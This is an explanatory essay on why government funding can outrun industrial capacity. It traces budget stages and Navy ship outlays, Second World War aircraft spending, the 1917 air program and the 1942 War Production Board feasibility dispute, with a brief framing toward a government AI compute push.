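# When government money outruns what industry can build, and what that implies for a crash AI program

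## From appropriation to delivered goods

A government that wants something quickly, whether bombers, a moon landing or a national stock of computing power, usually starts by voting money. Turning that money into goods takes factories, materials, skilled workers and officials who can write and supervise contracts, all of which grow far more slowly than a budget can. A program's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can turn into the intended goods by a given date at a tolerable cost. When funding exceeds that amount, industry delivers less than the legislature has funded.

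The gap matters most to a crash program, a government effort that accepts much higher costs to reach a goal sooner. The United States faced this gap in different forms during the Second World War, the Korean War and the Apollo program. It also matters for any planned government push in artificial intelligence, which would have to turn money into chips, chip factories and electric power. The gap is easy to misread because a program facing no shortage can still leave most of its money unspent for years when the things it buys take years to make. Telling this ordinary delay from a real shortage requires some budget terms and basic economics.

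### The path of a dollar

American agencies publish figures for nearly every stage between the vote and the payment, so federal spending is convenient to trace. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives the standard definitions of these stages in *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005).

Congress first grants budget authority, which is legal permission for an agency to commit the government to pay. It usually does this through an appropriation, which fixes the amount an agency may commit within a certain period. According to GAO, an appropriation sets no cash aside in the Treasury. The Treasury finds the cash when the bills arrive. Congress also passes authorization acts, which set up programs and their terms, but many of these supply no money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains in its guide to budget terms that "authorized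 to be appropriated" means a later act must provide the funds. A large figure in an authorization act may therefore come with no budget authority.

Congress sometimes lets an agency sign contracts before it has appropriated the money to pay for them. This contract authority requires a later appropriation, or earmarked receipts, to pay the bills. In his January 1951 budget message (Truman Library, 1951), President Truman asked for $4,075 million solely to pay for contracts signed under earlier contract authority. He rightly left that sum out of his total for new authority, since adding the original authority and the later appropriation together would count the same goods twice.

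After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, apportions it, releasing the total by quarter, by project or both. The agency head then allots shares to subordinates. Unless a law specifically allows it, the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing more than the apportioned amount or signing a contract before Congress appropriates the money. A willful violation can bring a fine or up to two years in prison.

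The Navy's main ship account, for example, received $25.475 billion from an act signed on February 3, 2026, four months after the fiscal year began, according to OpenOMB's *Shipbuilding and Conversion, Navy*. The account's 2026/2030 label means the Navy has until the end of fiscal 2030 to put the money under contract, and the general rule allows five more years to pay the bills. Another OpenOMB record for the account shows that before the Navy awards a new shipbuilding contract, it must send OMB the business case and the terms that limit cost growth, among other things. In one instance, also recorded by OpenOMB, OMB released $518 million for wages in nuclear-powered vessel programs on the condition that the Navy first submit a spending plan and then wait seven business days.

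The obligation comes when the Navy signs a contract with a shipyard. This is a binding commitment to pay, though the yard may not have cut any steel. An outlay is the payment itself, which the government makes in installments as work on the ship advances. Delivery comes last, and none of the budget terms measures it, so a program can record heavy outlays for years before the Navy receives a usable ship.

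The Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024) describes the same sequence and explains why it takes so long. Congress follows a policy of full funding for procurement and construction, which means it approves enough money in the first year to complete a given number of items, even if the builder needs many years. The final payment for an aircraft carrier may come a decade after the vote.

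### The ship order, and what counts as late

Suppose Congress appropriates 100 for a ship and the Navy signs the contract at once. The agreed schedule has the Navy paying 5 in the first year, then 20, 30, 25 and 20 in the years after. At the end of the first year, 95 is unspent, even though the yard has its workers and steel and the work is on schedule. That balance reflects time to build, the delay between order and delivery that exists even without shortages.

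The Navy pays for real ships even more slowly than in the example. The table compares the example with the rates at which the Department of Defense expects to pay out each new dollar in its main ship account.

| End of year | Example: paid that year | Example: paid so far | Example: unspent | Navy ship account: percent paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 25.5 |
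| 3 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 47 |
| 4 | 25 | 80 | 20 | 66 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 79 |

The remaining 21 percent in the Navy's account is paid out over another five years. By contrast, the department expects to pay out about 86 percent of an added dollar for Navy personnel in the first year, so an unspent balance that is routine in the first account can be alarming in the personnel account.

This is why large totals of unspent money prove little. OMB's *Balances of Budget Authority* (2026) puts the federal government's unspent balance at $5,103 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. Agencies had already committed $2,698 billion of that through contracts or other binding agreements. Even the uncommitted remainder has mostly ordinary explanations. Of the $2,143 billion in uncommitted authority that OMB expects at the end of 2026 (the accompanying text misdates the figure to 2025), $896 billion is in insurance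 funds and other financial reserves, meant to be spent only if something goes wrong. Programs with long lead times account for $236 billion. About $28 billion is in the federal highway account, where the balance is contract authority. Congress has usually capped that account's yearly commitments below the authority it granted, which can leave money unused even when road builders are ready to work.

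Comparing payments with the schedule shows how much of an unpaid balance needs explaining. In the earlier example of an order of 100, if the Navy has paid 12 by the end of year two, the balance is 88. The Navy was scheduled to have paid 25 by then, so 75 of the balance was expected and only the other 13 needs explaining.

The yard may be short of welders or waiting for a turbine, but the Navy may also have signed the contract late because it had no full-year budget. When Congress hasn't passed a budget by October 1, the start of the fiscal year, agencies run on a temporary measure called a continuing resolution. GAO examined defense commitments from fiscal 2013 through 2023 and found that continuing resolutions lasting more than three months slowed commitments early in the year, especially for procurement and research, but that commitments caught up later. The first thing to check is therefore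 the contract date. If the Navy signed on time and the yard still fell behind, the next place to look is the yard and its suppliers.

The schedule may also be wrong. CBO projects outlays from each year's budget authority using a "waterfall model" (CBO 2024), and an error in the assumed spending rate can look just like a program in trouble. In a review of its projections from 1984 to 2021, CBO names misestimates of how fast agencies spent their funding as a main source of error. Forecasters also disagree with each other. In *Estimated Outlay Rates for Defense Discretionary Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2006*, CBO expected the Navy to spend 12 percent of new ship money in the first year, while OMB expected 18 percent. By the end of the second year, their estimates were 35 and about 43 percent, a gap of about eight points for one account. A shortfall of 13 points is larger than that, but not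 by enough to ignore the choice of schedule.

A subtler problem is that forecasters base schedules on experience. Both 2006 estimates put the share of ship money spent after two years well above the 25.5 percent that the department now expects. Part of the change may come from a different mix of ships. But if yards slowed down because they could not find workers, the newer schedule already reflects that shortage, and a program could run exactly on time while supply was holding it back.

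### A test for what is holding output down

A government in a hurry needs to know whether more money would help a program that is behind. Payment records can show that the program is behind, but not whether more money would help. Finding that out requires a marginal test, which measures how much more the program would deliver by date T if it had one more dollar.

Suppose a navy expects ten ships by the end of 2030, and its budget then grows by 1 percent. If it now expects about 10.1 ships, output is rising in step with funds and the program is under a money ceiling. If the number barely changes, the program is under a supply ceiling, because physical inputs or skilled people are short. Most real cases fall somewhere between, so measuring how much output rises is more informative than naming the ceiling.

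The answer depends heavily on T. Extra funds may add nothing by 2028 but a good deal by 2035. The administration's 2027 request would raise the Navy's ship account by about 39 percent, to $65.8 billion, according to Fabey in *Pentagon budget 2027*. At the department's usual rate of 3.5 percent, only about $2.3 billion of the $65.8 billion would leave the Treasury in the first year. The number of ships delivered in 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the increase worked.

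An unmet goal also doesn't show whether money or industrial capacity is the limit. Labs (2026) told Congress in *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* that the Navy has tried to build a larger fleet for more than 20 years without reaching its targets. Too little money could explain that record, and so could yards unable to build faster. Even when the test gives an answer of zero, the limit may be legal rather than industrial. A highway agency at its legal cap gets nothing from an extra dollar of contract authority, but Congress could lift the cap with a vote, which it couldn't do for a shortage of trained welders next month.

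### Two simple models

Nobody can run the same program twice with different budgets, so the test needs a model of how money becomes output. Two models define the range of possibilities.

In the fixed-proportions model, every unit of output needs a set quantity of each input, and no input can stand in for another. If *x*₁ is the available amount of the first input and *a*₁ the amount each unit requires, and so on through *n* inputs, then

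output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ).

Suppose each ship needs 2 turbines, 500 worker-years and 4,000 tons of steel. By the deadline, the country can supply 12 turbines, 5,000 worker-years and 60,000 tons of steel. That is enough turbines for 6 ships, enough labor for 10 and enough steel for 15, so the country gets 6 ships. Turbines are the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits total output. The government could double the steel budget and see every steel contract signed, filled and paid on schedule without getting another ship, so prompt spending does not prove that the money is doing any good.

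Spending on turbines does help, up to a point. With 24 turbines, the country has enough for 12 ships but can build only 10, because labor is now the bottleneck. A planner who estimates the cost of the whole program from the cost of relieving the first shortage will underestimate it.

Real producers are more flexible than this. They pay overtime, substitute one alloy for another, redesign a part or bring an old machine back into use, all at rising cost. The other model captures this through supply elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent, over a stated period. If this elasticity, *e*, is constant, quantity is proportional to price raised to the power *e*. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price raised to the power 1 + *e*. Quantity therefore grows as spending raised to the power *e*/(1 + *e*), and price as spending raised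 to the power 1/(1 + *e*).

In a sluggish industry with *e* = 0.25, doubling spending raises quantity by about 15 percent and price by about 74 percent. In a responsive industry with *e* = 2, it raises quantity by about 59 percent and price by about 26 percent. The formula also implies that the last dollar buys a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of what the average dollar buys, which is one fifth in the sluggish industry and two thirds in the responsive one. The last dollar buys less because the buyer pays the higher price on every unit, including those it would have bought anyway.

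To double the quantity, the buyer must spend about 2.8 times as much at *e* = 2 and 32 times as much at *e* = 0.25. The assumption of constant elasticity isn't reliable over so wide a range, but doubling the quantity does take more spending when elasticity is lower. A crash program can therefore be possible in principle but absurdly expensive.

The model assumes one buyer and a price free to move. If a government freezes prices, the same scarcity turns into a queue.

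### Why elasticity grows with time

An elasticity means little unless the period it covers is stated. Within a few weeks of a surge in orders, suppliers can sell from inventory and run overtime. Over several months, they can hire and train workers for another shift. Building new plants, training a new generation of engineers, or developing a second firm that can make a difficult component takes years. Because longer periods allow kinds of expansion that are impossible sooner at any price, an industry with an elasticity of 0.25 over one year might plausibly reach 2 over six or seven.

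Construction time determines how quickly an appropriation becomes delivered goods. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) centers its model of the postwar American economy on the assumption that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct. The paper is about the business cycle, but the assumption matters just as much for procurement. If a turbine factory takes three years to build and nobody has started one, then for the next three years turbine output can grow only as far as the existing factories can be pushed. The time needed to build a ship is an ordinary delay, but a shortage can last because the factory that makes the ship's turbines also takes time to build.

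Waiting does not guarantee that industry will expand its capacity. A firm that expects orders to end after two years has little reason to build a plant that lasts thirty years, even if this year's price is high. Full funding helps somewhat, because a shipyard with money for the whole ship can plan and order for all of it, but it doesn't assure the yard of money for the next ship.

### Four forms of the gap

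When funding outruns supply, the excess goes into higher prices, unfinished work and unspent funds. For example, a government votes 100 for ten ships at 10 each. On the day all ten are due, it has received six at 12 each, for a total of 72. It has paid another 10 toward unfinished hulls, and 18 remains unspent. The four missing ships were worth 40 at the planned price, which equals the 18 in unspent funds, the 10 paid toward late ships and the 12 in extra cost on the six delivered.

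Unspent funds are the easiest part to see, but also the easiest to misread, for the reasons the ship order shows. They make up the largest part when agencies cannot place contracts or suppliers cannot perform them. American aircraft funding in the Second World War is a test case for this possibility.

Outlays can look healthy even when deliveries are late, because the government pays for work in progress. Finding the delays requires comparing the number of goods finished with the number promised by each date.

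When prices rise, an agency can spend every dollar on time but get fewer goods for the money, and the program will look fully successful to anyone who tracks only spending. Prices can also rise early, as they did in the Korean War build-up, when bidding for labor and materials began as contracts were signed.

A program's accounts don't show whether its goods were taken from other users. Suppose an industry can make at most 100 turbines a year, and the navy buys 10 of them. The navy can outbid power companies and get 20 instead. Its extra money passes the marginal test because it brought extra turbines, but the country has no more turbines than before, and some power stations will open late. A government can make the same transfer without bidding by issuing a priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill some contracts before others. The navy's accounts then show delivery on time and at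 the planned price, while the power companies get their turbines late.

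## What unspent balances show: aircraft money in the Second World War

At the end of June 1942, the Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the US Air Force, had paid out only about 13 percent of the money Congress had appropriated for it over the previous three fiscal years. One possible explanation is that factories could not keep up with the funding, but there are two others.

Money can go unspent for two reasons other than a supply ceiling. The first is that goods take time to build, in which case officials sign contracts promptly and the goods arrive on a realistic schedule. The second is that the need disappears, because the war ends or planners discover that they ordered too much. Agencies then cancel contracts and the legislature takes money back, even though the factories could have filled the orders. Under a supply ceiling, officials sign contracts on time but deliveries fall behind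 a schedule that informed people thought possible, firms turn down orders or quote distant delivery dates, and the inputs that ran short appear in records from the period.

The three cases differ in the dates of the contracts, the record of deliveries and how the balance finally went away. More than one explanation can hold in the same program, as happened with American military aircraft.

### The Army Air Forces' accounts

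The *Army Air Forces Statistical Digest* (1945) lists yearly appropriations and payments. The table below shows them beside the number of military aircraft that factories completed and the government accepted each fiscal year. The aircraft totals are sums of the monthly counts in the digest's chapter *Aircraft and Equipment*. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1942 ended on June 30, 1942.

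| Fiscal year | Cash appropriated ($ billion) | Paid out ($ billion) | Unspent at year's end, counting from fiscal 1940 ($ billion) | Military aircraft accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 2,214 (January to June only) |
| 1941 | 2.17 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 11,149 |
| 1942 | 23.05 | 2.55 | 22.14 | 32,740 |
| 1943 | 11.32 | 9.39 | 24.07 | 64,193 |
| 1944 | 23.66 | 13.09 | 34.64 | 99,921 |
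| 1945 | 1.61 | 11.36 | 24.89 | 81,577 |

The unspent column is simple subtraction and ignores any money that lapsed or that Congress took back. The aircraft column includes planes for the Navy and for allies, which the money columns do not cover, so dividing the money by the number of aircraft would not give the price of a plane.

Irving B. Holley Jr., who wrote *Buying Aircraft*, the Army's official history of aircraft procurement, warned against reading too much into figures like these. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *AAF budget execution during WWII*, he noted that payments usually lag appropriations, and that in wartime the government may also recover some of the money by renegotiating prices, or never pay it because it cancels orders. He thought that in wartime, obligations often gave a better picture of current production than either appropriations or payments.

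Acquisition Talk, a weblog on defense procurement, reports that the Army Air Forces' budget authority grew by a factor of 124 between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1942, while its obligations grew by a factor of only 23. The digest's figures give almost the same ratios, 123.6 and 23.6, but the smaller one is the growth in payments, so the blog seems to have mislabeled payments as obligations. The distinction matters because slow contracting would point to overloaded procurement offices, whereas slow payment may only mean that planes take time to build.

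Aircraft output grew more slowly than either money or payments. Factories delivered 2,214 military planes in the first half of 1940 and 20,630 in the first half of 1942, roughly a ninefold increase. The count understates the growth because the planes were getting bigger. Heavy bomber output rose from 61 in 1940 to 2,615 in 1942. Still, money grew 124-fold and payments 24-fold while the number of planes grew ninefold, so it looks as if the budget outran what industry could build.

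Much of that appearance comes from the accounting. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so the government had less than seven months to pay out any money Congress voted in response before fiscal 1942 ended. The digest also counts only cash appropriations. In 1940 and 1941 the Air Corps, as the Army's air arm was then called, signed some of its contracts under contract authority, so it could order more planes in those years than the table suggests. Some later cash probably paid for those earlier orders. The payments are also incomplete because the table leaves out foreign aid funds, which Holley notes accounted for nearly $2.5 billion of obligations in 1942 alone.

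A more useful measure is how long payments took to catch up with appropriations, which was less than a year in mid-1942 and about two years by mid-1944. By June 1942 the Army Air Forces had paid out $3.3 billion, already more than the $2.4 billion that Congress had appropriated for fiscal 1940 and 1941 together. By June 1944 it had paid out $25.7 billion, about what Congress had appropriated through June 1942. By June 1945 it had paid out $37.1 billion, about what Congress had appropriated through June 1943.

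A two-year lag is not alarming for aircraft. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, Army planners had to forecast their needs far ahead because some items took as long as two years to produce. Production time could therefore account for most of the balance, though perhaps not all of it, since two years was the planners' figure for the slowest items, not the average. The forecasts may also have included some time spent waiting for scarce parts. Whether factories were holding the program back has to be judged from deliveries.

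### Orders and deliveries, 1940 to 1942

The Air Corps had little trouble awarding contracts, at least at the start. By September 9, 1940, Congress had appropriated or authorized almost $2.5 billion for 18,641 Air Corps planes. The Air Corps had awarded contracts for them by October 30, about seven weeks later, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Its yearly appropriation had been about $70 million in 1939.

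The factories had more trouble. In July 1940 American and British officials agreed on a delivery schedule for all the military planes the two countries were buying from American industry. The table compares that schedule with the digest's monthly counts.

| Period | Planned | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| July 1940 to March 1941 | 12,899 | 6,942 |
| April to September 1941 | 9,789 | 9,443 |
| October 1941 to March 1942 | 10,779 | 16,391 |
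| Whole period | 33,467 | 32,776 |

In the first nine months, industry delivered little more than half of what the officials had planned. More money would not have helped much, because the Air Corps had already placed its orders and the plants and trained workers to fill them did not exist yet. This looks like a supply ceiling if the deadline is April 1941, but not if it is April 1942, because by then industry had made up nearly the whole shortfall. We would expect this pattern when supply elasticity is low over months and much higher over years.

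The July schedule was only a tentative objective, and some of the early shortfall reflects its planners' optimism. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who was in charge of production on the government's defense commission, had a better sense of the pace. When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, Knudsen warned that they would take two and a half years. The factories fell far short of the schedule in the first year, but counting from July 1940, they passed 50,000 planes in August 1942, about four months sooner than Knudsen had predicted.

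The Army's shortage was worse than industry-wide totals suggest, because Britain had a higher priority for deliveries. At the end of March 1941 the Air Corps' main combat force had 543 combat aircraft, and its commanders considered only 38 of them first-line planes fit for combat. The goal for that June was 1,900. The official history attributes the shortfall to slow production and British priority, but also to the Air Corps' own decisions to put off delivery of many planes so that it could have later models, and to give training planes precedence over combat planes. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, was not sure he wanted the planes early. He argued in late 1940 that the Army needed the capacity to produce them in a war, and that building large numbers before then would leave it with obsolete aircraft.

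This makes the early balance harder to interpret as a failure, because some of the money was meant to get factories built. Manufacturers needed to know before the summer of 1941 what the government would want after June 1942, or they would have had no reason to keep their capacity at its peak. For that reason, General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, pressed for another 15,000 planes in fiscal 1943. He said it made no difference whether the government sold the surplus, gave it away or melted it down, as long as the factories kept working. Congress funded planes well before factories could deliver them, and the promise of those orders helped get the factories built.

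Clearer evidence of a shortage comes from 1943. *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), a statistical volume prepared for the Army's official history, reports that shortages of manpower, materials and plant held back the growth of War Department procurement that year. The value of Army Air Forces deliveries grew by 38 percent in the second quarter of 1942 and by 15 to 25 percent a quarter in 1943. By the second quarter of 1944 it had stopped growing.

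Anyone watching the unspent balance would have concluded the opposite. In June 1942, when deliveries were growing fastest, 87 percent of all the money appropriated since fiscal 1940 was unspent. By June 1943, in the middle of the year of shortages, that share had fallen to 66 percent, mainly because Congress voted only half as much new money in fiscal 1943 as in the year before, while factories delivered on orders from 1941 and 1942.

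### The balance when the war ended

On June 30, 1945, with Germany defeated and Japan still fighting, the Army Air Forces still had $15.33 billion to pay on contracts it had signed, according to Holley. By November the figure had fallen to about $5 billion, which he attributes more to cancelled contracts than to deliveries.

The payment records support his account. In July and August 1945 the Army Air Forces paid out $1.35 billion. Even if it had kept paying at that rate through November, payments would have accounted for only about $3.4 billion of the roughly $10.3 billion that disappeared. Crawford and Cook count about 135,000 contract terminations across the War Department between 1943 and 1948, more than half of them in August 1945.

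The $15.33 billion is therefore weak evidence of what industry could build. It equaled about 16 months of payments at the fiscal 1945 rate, which is unremarkable for goods that took up to two years to produce. Most of it was never spent because the war ended. Factories probably also had spare capacity, since they delivered 9,086 military planes in March 1944 and 5,713 in June 1945. The later planes were larger on average, but the value of Army Air Forces deliveries also fell by about a fifth between the second quarter of 1944 and the second quarter of 1945.

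Needs had also been shrinking before the war ended. The digest's preface (Army Air Forces, 1945) describes a study of the bombs dropped in 1943, which found that planned production would far exceed what the available planes could use, even with a generous reserve. Planners cut the bomb program and saved several billion dollars. Someone who saw only the unspent bomb money might have blamed the munitions plants, but the limit was the number of planes available to drop the bombs.

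Planes also became cheaper. Crawford and Cook's index of Army Air Forces contract prices fell by 43 percent between January 1942 and August 1945, as manufacturers moved from experimental models to mass production and the government renegotiated contracts. An appropriation based on 1942 prices could buy the planned number of aircraft with money left over. Falling prices do not prove that supply was plentiful, because the government negotiated these prices and an ordinary market might have bid them up.

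### The money Congress took back

If a program is no longer needed, the legislature can rescind, or cancel, budget authority it has already granted. Congress did this on a very large scale after the Second World War. The rescission totals cover all federal war programs, not just aircraft.

In September 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender, President Truman sent Congress his first list of proposed cuts, covering 28 agencies outside the War and Navy Departments. He asked Congress to cancel $2.76 billion of appropriations, about 37 percent of what those agencies had available, and $795 million of contract authority. He wrote in his letter (Truman Library, 1945) that he would recommend only cuts justified by present or clearly foreseeable conditions, and would leave the rest until he could judge their effects.

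The military cuts were much larger. By the end of its 1945 session, Congress had approved net rescissions of $50.3 billion, according to a White House release attached to a letter from Truman (1946). The rescission bill had not become law by January, so Truman blocked agencies from using the money until new legislation passed. He signed the *First Supplemental Surplus Appropriation Rescission Act, 1946* (1946) on February 18, and a second act followed in May. By June, Congress had repealed $53.9 billion in cash appropriations and $4.7 billion in contract authority, according to the Otago Daily Times' *America's Finances* (1946). In January 1947, the White House put the total effect of five rounds of rescissions at more than $64 billion (Truman Library, 1947).

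Congress apparently voted so much unneeded money because it was funding another year of war. Fiscal 1946 began on July 1, 1945, about six weeks before Japan surrendered, and the acts of 1946 reduced funds available for that year. Legislators had foreseen that some of the money might not be needed. Truman's September letter refers to a procedure for cutting back war appropriations that Congress had enacted in 1944. Voting too much was the safer error, because a later Congress could cancel surplus money but could not make up for planes ordered too late.

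The $64 billion is not evidence that American industry had reached its limit. Agencies may have been unable to place a small part of it because suppliers were already at capacity, but the totals do not separate that part from the rest.

### The $640 million air program of 1917

The First World War is a harder case because all three explanations seem to apply. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, it had almost no military aircraft industry. In May the French government asked it to build 16,500 planes by 1918. According to *American Failure*, a history of the program, a group of Army officers under General Benjamin Foulois then drew up a plan for 22,625 planes and 45,250 engines without having settled on the types. The War Department asked Congress for $640 million and promised planes at the front by May 1918.

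Congress agreed after little debate, and President Wilson signed the bill on July 24, 1917. *Airplane Bill Becomes Law*, a newspaper report from that day, described the 20,000-odd planes as only a "first increment." The Army's aviation appropriation rose from $18.7 million in fiscal 1917 to $735 million in fiscal 1918 and $952 million in fiscal 1919.

The industry that was to build these planes had turned out only about 200 aircraft in the preceding years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hunt (2021), an Air Force officer who wrote about the prewar air service, recounts that the government had recently ordered far fewer planes, 366 from nine companies, and received only 64. One firm, Curtiss, was making 100 training planes a month for the British, so American factories could produce simple aircraft in quantity, but they had little experience with the fast-changing combat types the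 plan required.

American factories built thousands of planes before the war ended in November 1918, most of them trainers, but never reached the target of 22,625. The main American-built combat plane was the DH-4, a British design with an American engine. The War Department had promised a fleet at the front by May 1918, but the first DH-4 arrived in France only that month, and American crews did not fly it in combat until August. About 1,200 had reached France by the armistice.

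The Army's tables record no aviation payments before fiscal 1921, so they do not show how much of the money was unspent at any point in the war. The deliveries alone suggest that supply limited the number of combat planes. Another $100 million in July 1917 would have put hardly any more of them over the front by May 1918, because the Army had not yet chosen which planes to build and few American engineers knew how to design them.

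The deadline was also unrealistic. The War Department had allowed less than ten months between the appropriation and planes at the front. A generation later, with a far larger industry and existing designs, Army planners were allowing up to two years for some aircraft items. Even an industry with no shortages would probably have missed the War Department's deadline. But Congress appropriated the later $952 million for a fiscal year that was only four months old when the war ended, so the need for much of that money disappeared before anyone could find out whether factories would have met it.

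Poor management may also have delayed the program. Taint, a retired Air Force officer who reassessed the program, notes that car makers, rather than the aviation industry, dominated the government board in charge of buying aircraft. If better choices by the board could have produced more combat planes from the same factories, then some of the apparent industrial limit was administrative, and replacing the board's members would have helped more than appropriating more money.

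The $640 million did have an effect, though a slower one than the War Department had promised. *Airpower in 20th Century* calls the goal of a large force at the front by spring 1918 totally beyond American industry, but credits the money with quickly creating engine companies, aircraft manufacturers and airfields. As in 1940, the appropriation first bought capacity. In 1940 the country had more than a year to use that capacity before it entered the war, while in 1918 the war ended just as output was becoming large.

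## Whether a program is feasible at all: the 1942 dispute over American war production

In 1917 Congress funded the air program after little debate about whether American factories could build it. Early in 1942, a small group of economists at the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, asked the same question about the entire American war program. They concluded that the country could not produce what the armed services and other agencies had planned for 1942 and 1943. The Army's chief supply officer rejected their findings, and the argument lasted until the autumn.

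By March 1942 the war munitions program exceeded $140 billion, and Congress had funded nearly everything the armed services wanted through 1942, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). Procurement officers were under heavy pressure to sign contracts quickly.

Robert Nathan, the committee's 33-year-old chairman, was an unlikely advocate of a smaller program. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called him an "all-out expansionist" who had helped win approval for the Victory Program, the plan for defeating Germany and its allies. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics who later won the Nobel prize in economics, did much of the analysis.

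### A limit on the whole economy

A program is feasible if the economy can produce it by its date and still supply the minimum that civilians need to live and work. Let *Y* be the most the country can produce in a year, *C* the civilian minimum, *P* the pay and upkeep of the armed forces, and *W* the weapons and war construction in the program. The program is feasible only if

*W* + *P* ≤ *Y* − *C*.

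A bottleneck is a narrower problem than infeasibility. In March 1942 American plants could make about 60 million gallons a year of toluene, a chemical used in TNT, and the programs planned for 1943 needed 300 million. The government could relieve the shortage by equipping oil refineries to make toluene, but the equipment would take steel, machine tools and skilled workers from other war plants. When a program is infeasible, the government may be able to relieve any one shortage but not all of them at once.

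A program can also stall for lack of one part even when the economy has ample total capacity for it, so passing the feasibility test does not guarantee delivery.

### How the economists made their estimate

Kuznets began with potential national output, which economists could estimate from the number of available workers. Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer (1942) did this separately in *The National Product and Its Composition*. They put unemployment at about 4 million in January 1942 and expected the armed forces to take about that many people, so any increase in civilian employment would have to come from other groups, mainly women and students. They expected 3 million more people to be at work in 1943 than in 1941. In recent years each additional million workers had come with about $5 billion of additional output, so they added $15 billion to the 1941 gross national product of $113.5 billion, which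 gave about $128 billion. They settled on $125 billion as a reasonable expectation and $130 billion as attainable under favorable conditions.

The War Production Board used national income, a narrower measure that leaves out depreciation and business taxes. In February 1942 Nathan estimated it at $105 to $110 billion for 1942 and about $125 billion for 1943.

Kuznets then checked the program against materials, plant and labor. A Hoover Institution review of *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, Jim Lacey's history of the dispute, summarizes Kuznets's report. For 1942 he expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder. For 1943 he added copper and zinc, plus steel and aluminum once he allowed for essential civilian uses. Some machine tools were so scarce that makers would need more than two years to supply the number required in 1942. He also concluded that the armed forces,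 war plants, farms and civilian industry together needed more workers than the country could provide.

Thomas Blaisdell, another member of the committee, doubted that total labor was the limit. He worried more about shortages of particular skills and about workers living far from the new plants. The conclusion that the program was too big did not depend on a shortage of any single resource, so the economists could accept it without agreeing on which input would run out first. In September the committee explained that its conclusion rested mainly on how fast production had been rising and how fast it could reasonably be expected to rise.

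As with aircraft in 1941, feasibility depended partly on the deadline. In September 1942, steel supply was forecast to fall 11 percent short of requirements in the last quarter of that year, but only 3 percent short on average over the 18 months to the end of 1943.

The civilian minimum was the least certain part of the calculation, because it depended on how much the government was willing to take from civilians. In March some members of the committee blamed delays on scarce materials. Nathan replied that the country had the materials but the government had not cut civilian production enough. The committee heard that about 45 percent of national effort could go to the war in 1942. T. P. Wright, an aircraft official at the board, thought the upper limit was about 68 percent, based on British and German experience.

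### The targets and the gap

By March 1942 the agencies' plans for weapons and war construction came to $62.6 billion for 1942 and $110.1 billion for 1943. Military pay and upkeep would add about $9 billion in 1942 and $11 to $12 billion in 1943.

The 1943 plan would have taken about $122 billion out of a national income of $125 billion. The remaining $3 billion understates what civilians would have had, because a country at war can put off replacing worn-out equipment, and weapons prices include some business taxes. Adding back the difference between gross national product and national income, about $20 billion in 1940, would leave about $23 billion for all civilian purposes. Consumers alone had spent $66 billion that year. Even with Wright's 68 percent, the country could have produced only about $73 billion of weapons and construction.

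The economists reached their own figures partly by estimating how fast spending could grow. In January and February 1942, war spending, including pay, ran at $2.5 billion a month. Stacy May, the board's head of statistics, expected $4 billion by June. If the rate reached $6 billion in December, spending would average about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion for the year. Subtracting pay left roughly $40 billion for weapons and construction. Meeting the agencies' targets would have required about $10 billion a month by December, four times the rate at the start of the year.

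May estimated 1943 production by multiplying the December rate by twelve, which gave $72 billion, or about $60 billion after subtracting pay. Edward Dickinson, the committee's executive director, pointed out that this method allowed for no growth during 1943. By September the committee had raised its estimate.

| When estimated | Program year | Agencies' program ($ billion) | Judged feasible ($ billion) | Program above feasible level |
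|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | 62.6 | 40 | 56% |
| March 1942 | 1943 | 110.1 | 60 | 84% |
| September 1942 | 1942 | 55 | 45–47 | 17–22% |
| September 1942 | 1943, with unfinished 1942 work | 97 | 75–80 | 21–29% |

The gap shrank because the agencies lowered their plans and the economists raised their estimates. The March estimates used 1941 prices, so higher prices may account for some of the increase in the estimates. In March no reasonable change in the assumptions would have closed the gap, but by September it was small enough for a critic to argue that the estimates might be wrong.

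May and Nathan also suggested in March where to cut. Their proposal left aircraft and merchant ships alone, reduced Army ordnance from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion, and cut military and other non-industrial construction by about half. They told Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, that they were not defending the individual cuts and offered them only as a starting point.

### Somervell's case

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who headed the Army's Services of Supply, answered the committee in September, in a reply quoted in the Hoover Institution review. He agreed that the board needed better control of production schedules but rejected nearly everything else, and he recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men." He called the data unreliable and said that the differences between Kuznets's estimates were not large enough "to justify a wholesale change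 in goals." He said he would rather trust the president, Nelson and soldiers who knew production than a board of economists and statisticians with no responsibility for it.

He had a reasonable case, though his tone has made it easy to dismiss him. In six months the committee had raised its own estimate for 1943 by at least a quarter. If Nelson had imposed the March figure of $60 billion, he would have held the program well below what the same economists soon thought possible. Roosevelt's 1940 call for 50,000 planes had also looked extravagant, but factories met it sooner than the head of production had predicted.

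High targets can also raise output. A large order gives a manufacturer a reason to add a night shift or find new subcontractors, and a large program gives officials a reason to take materials from civilian industry. The economists accepted this. In March the committee judged that the country could not meet the president's target of 60,000 planes in 1942, but it recommended keeping the target "at least for psychological reasons" while changing the mix of types. In September it agreed that a large program was a powerful stimulus.

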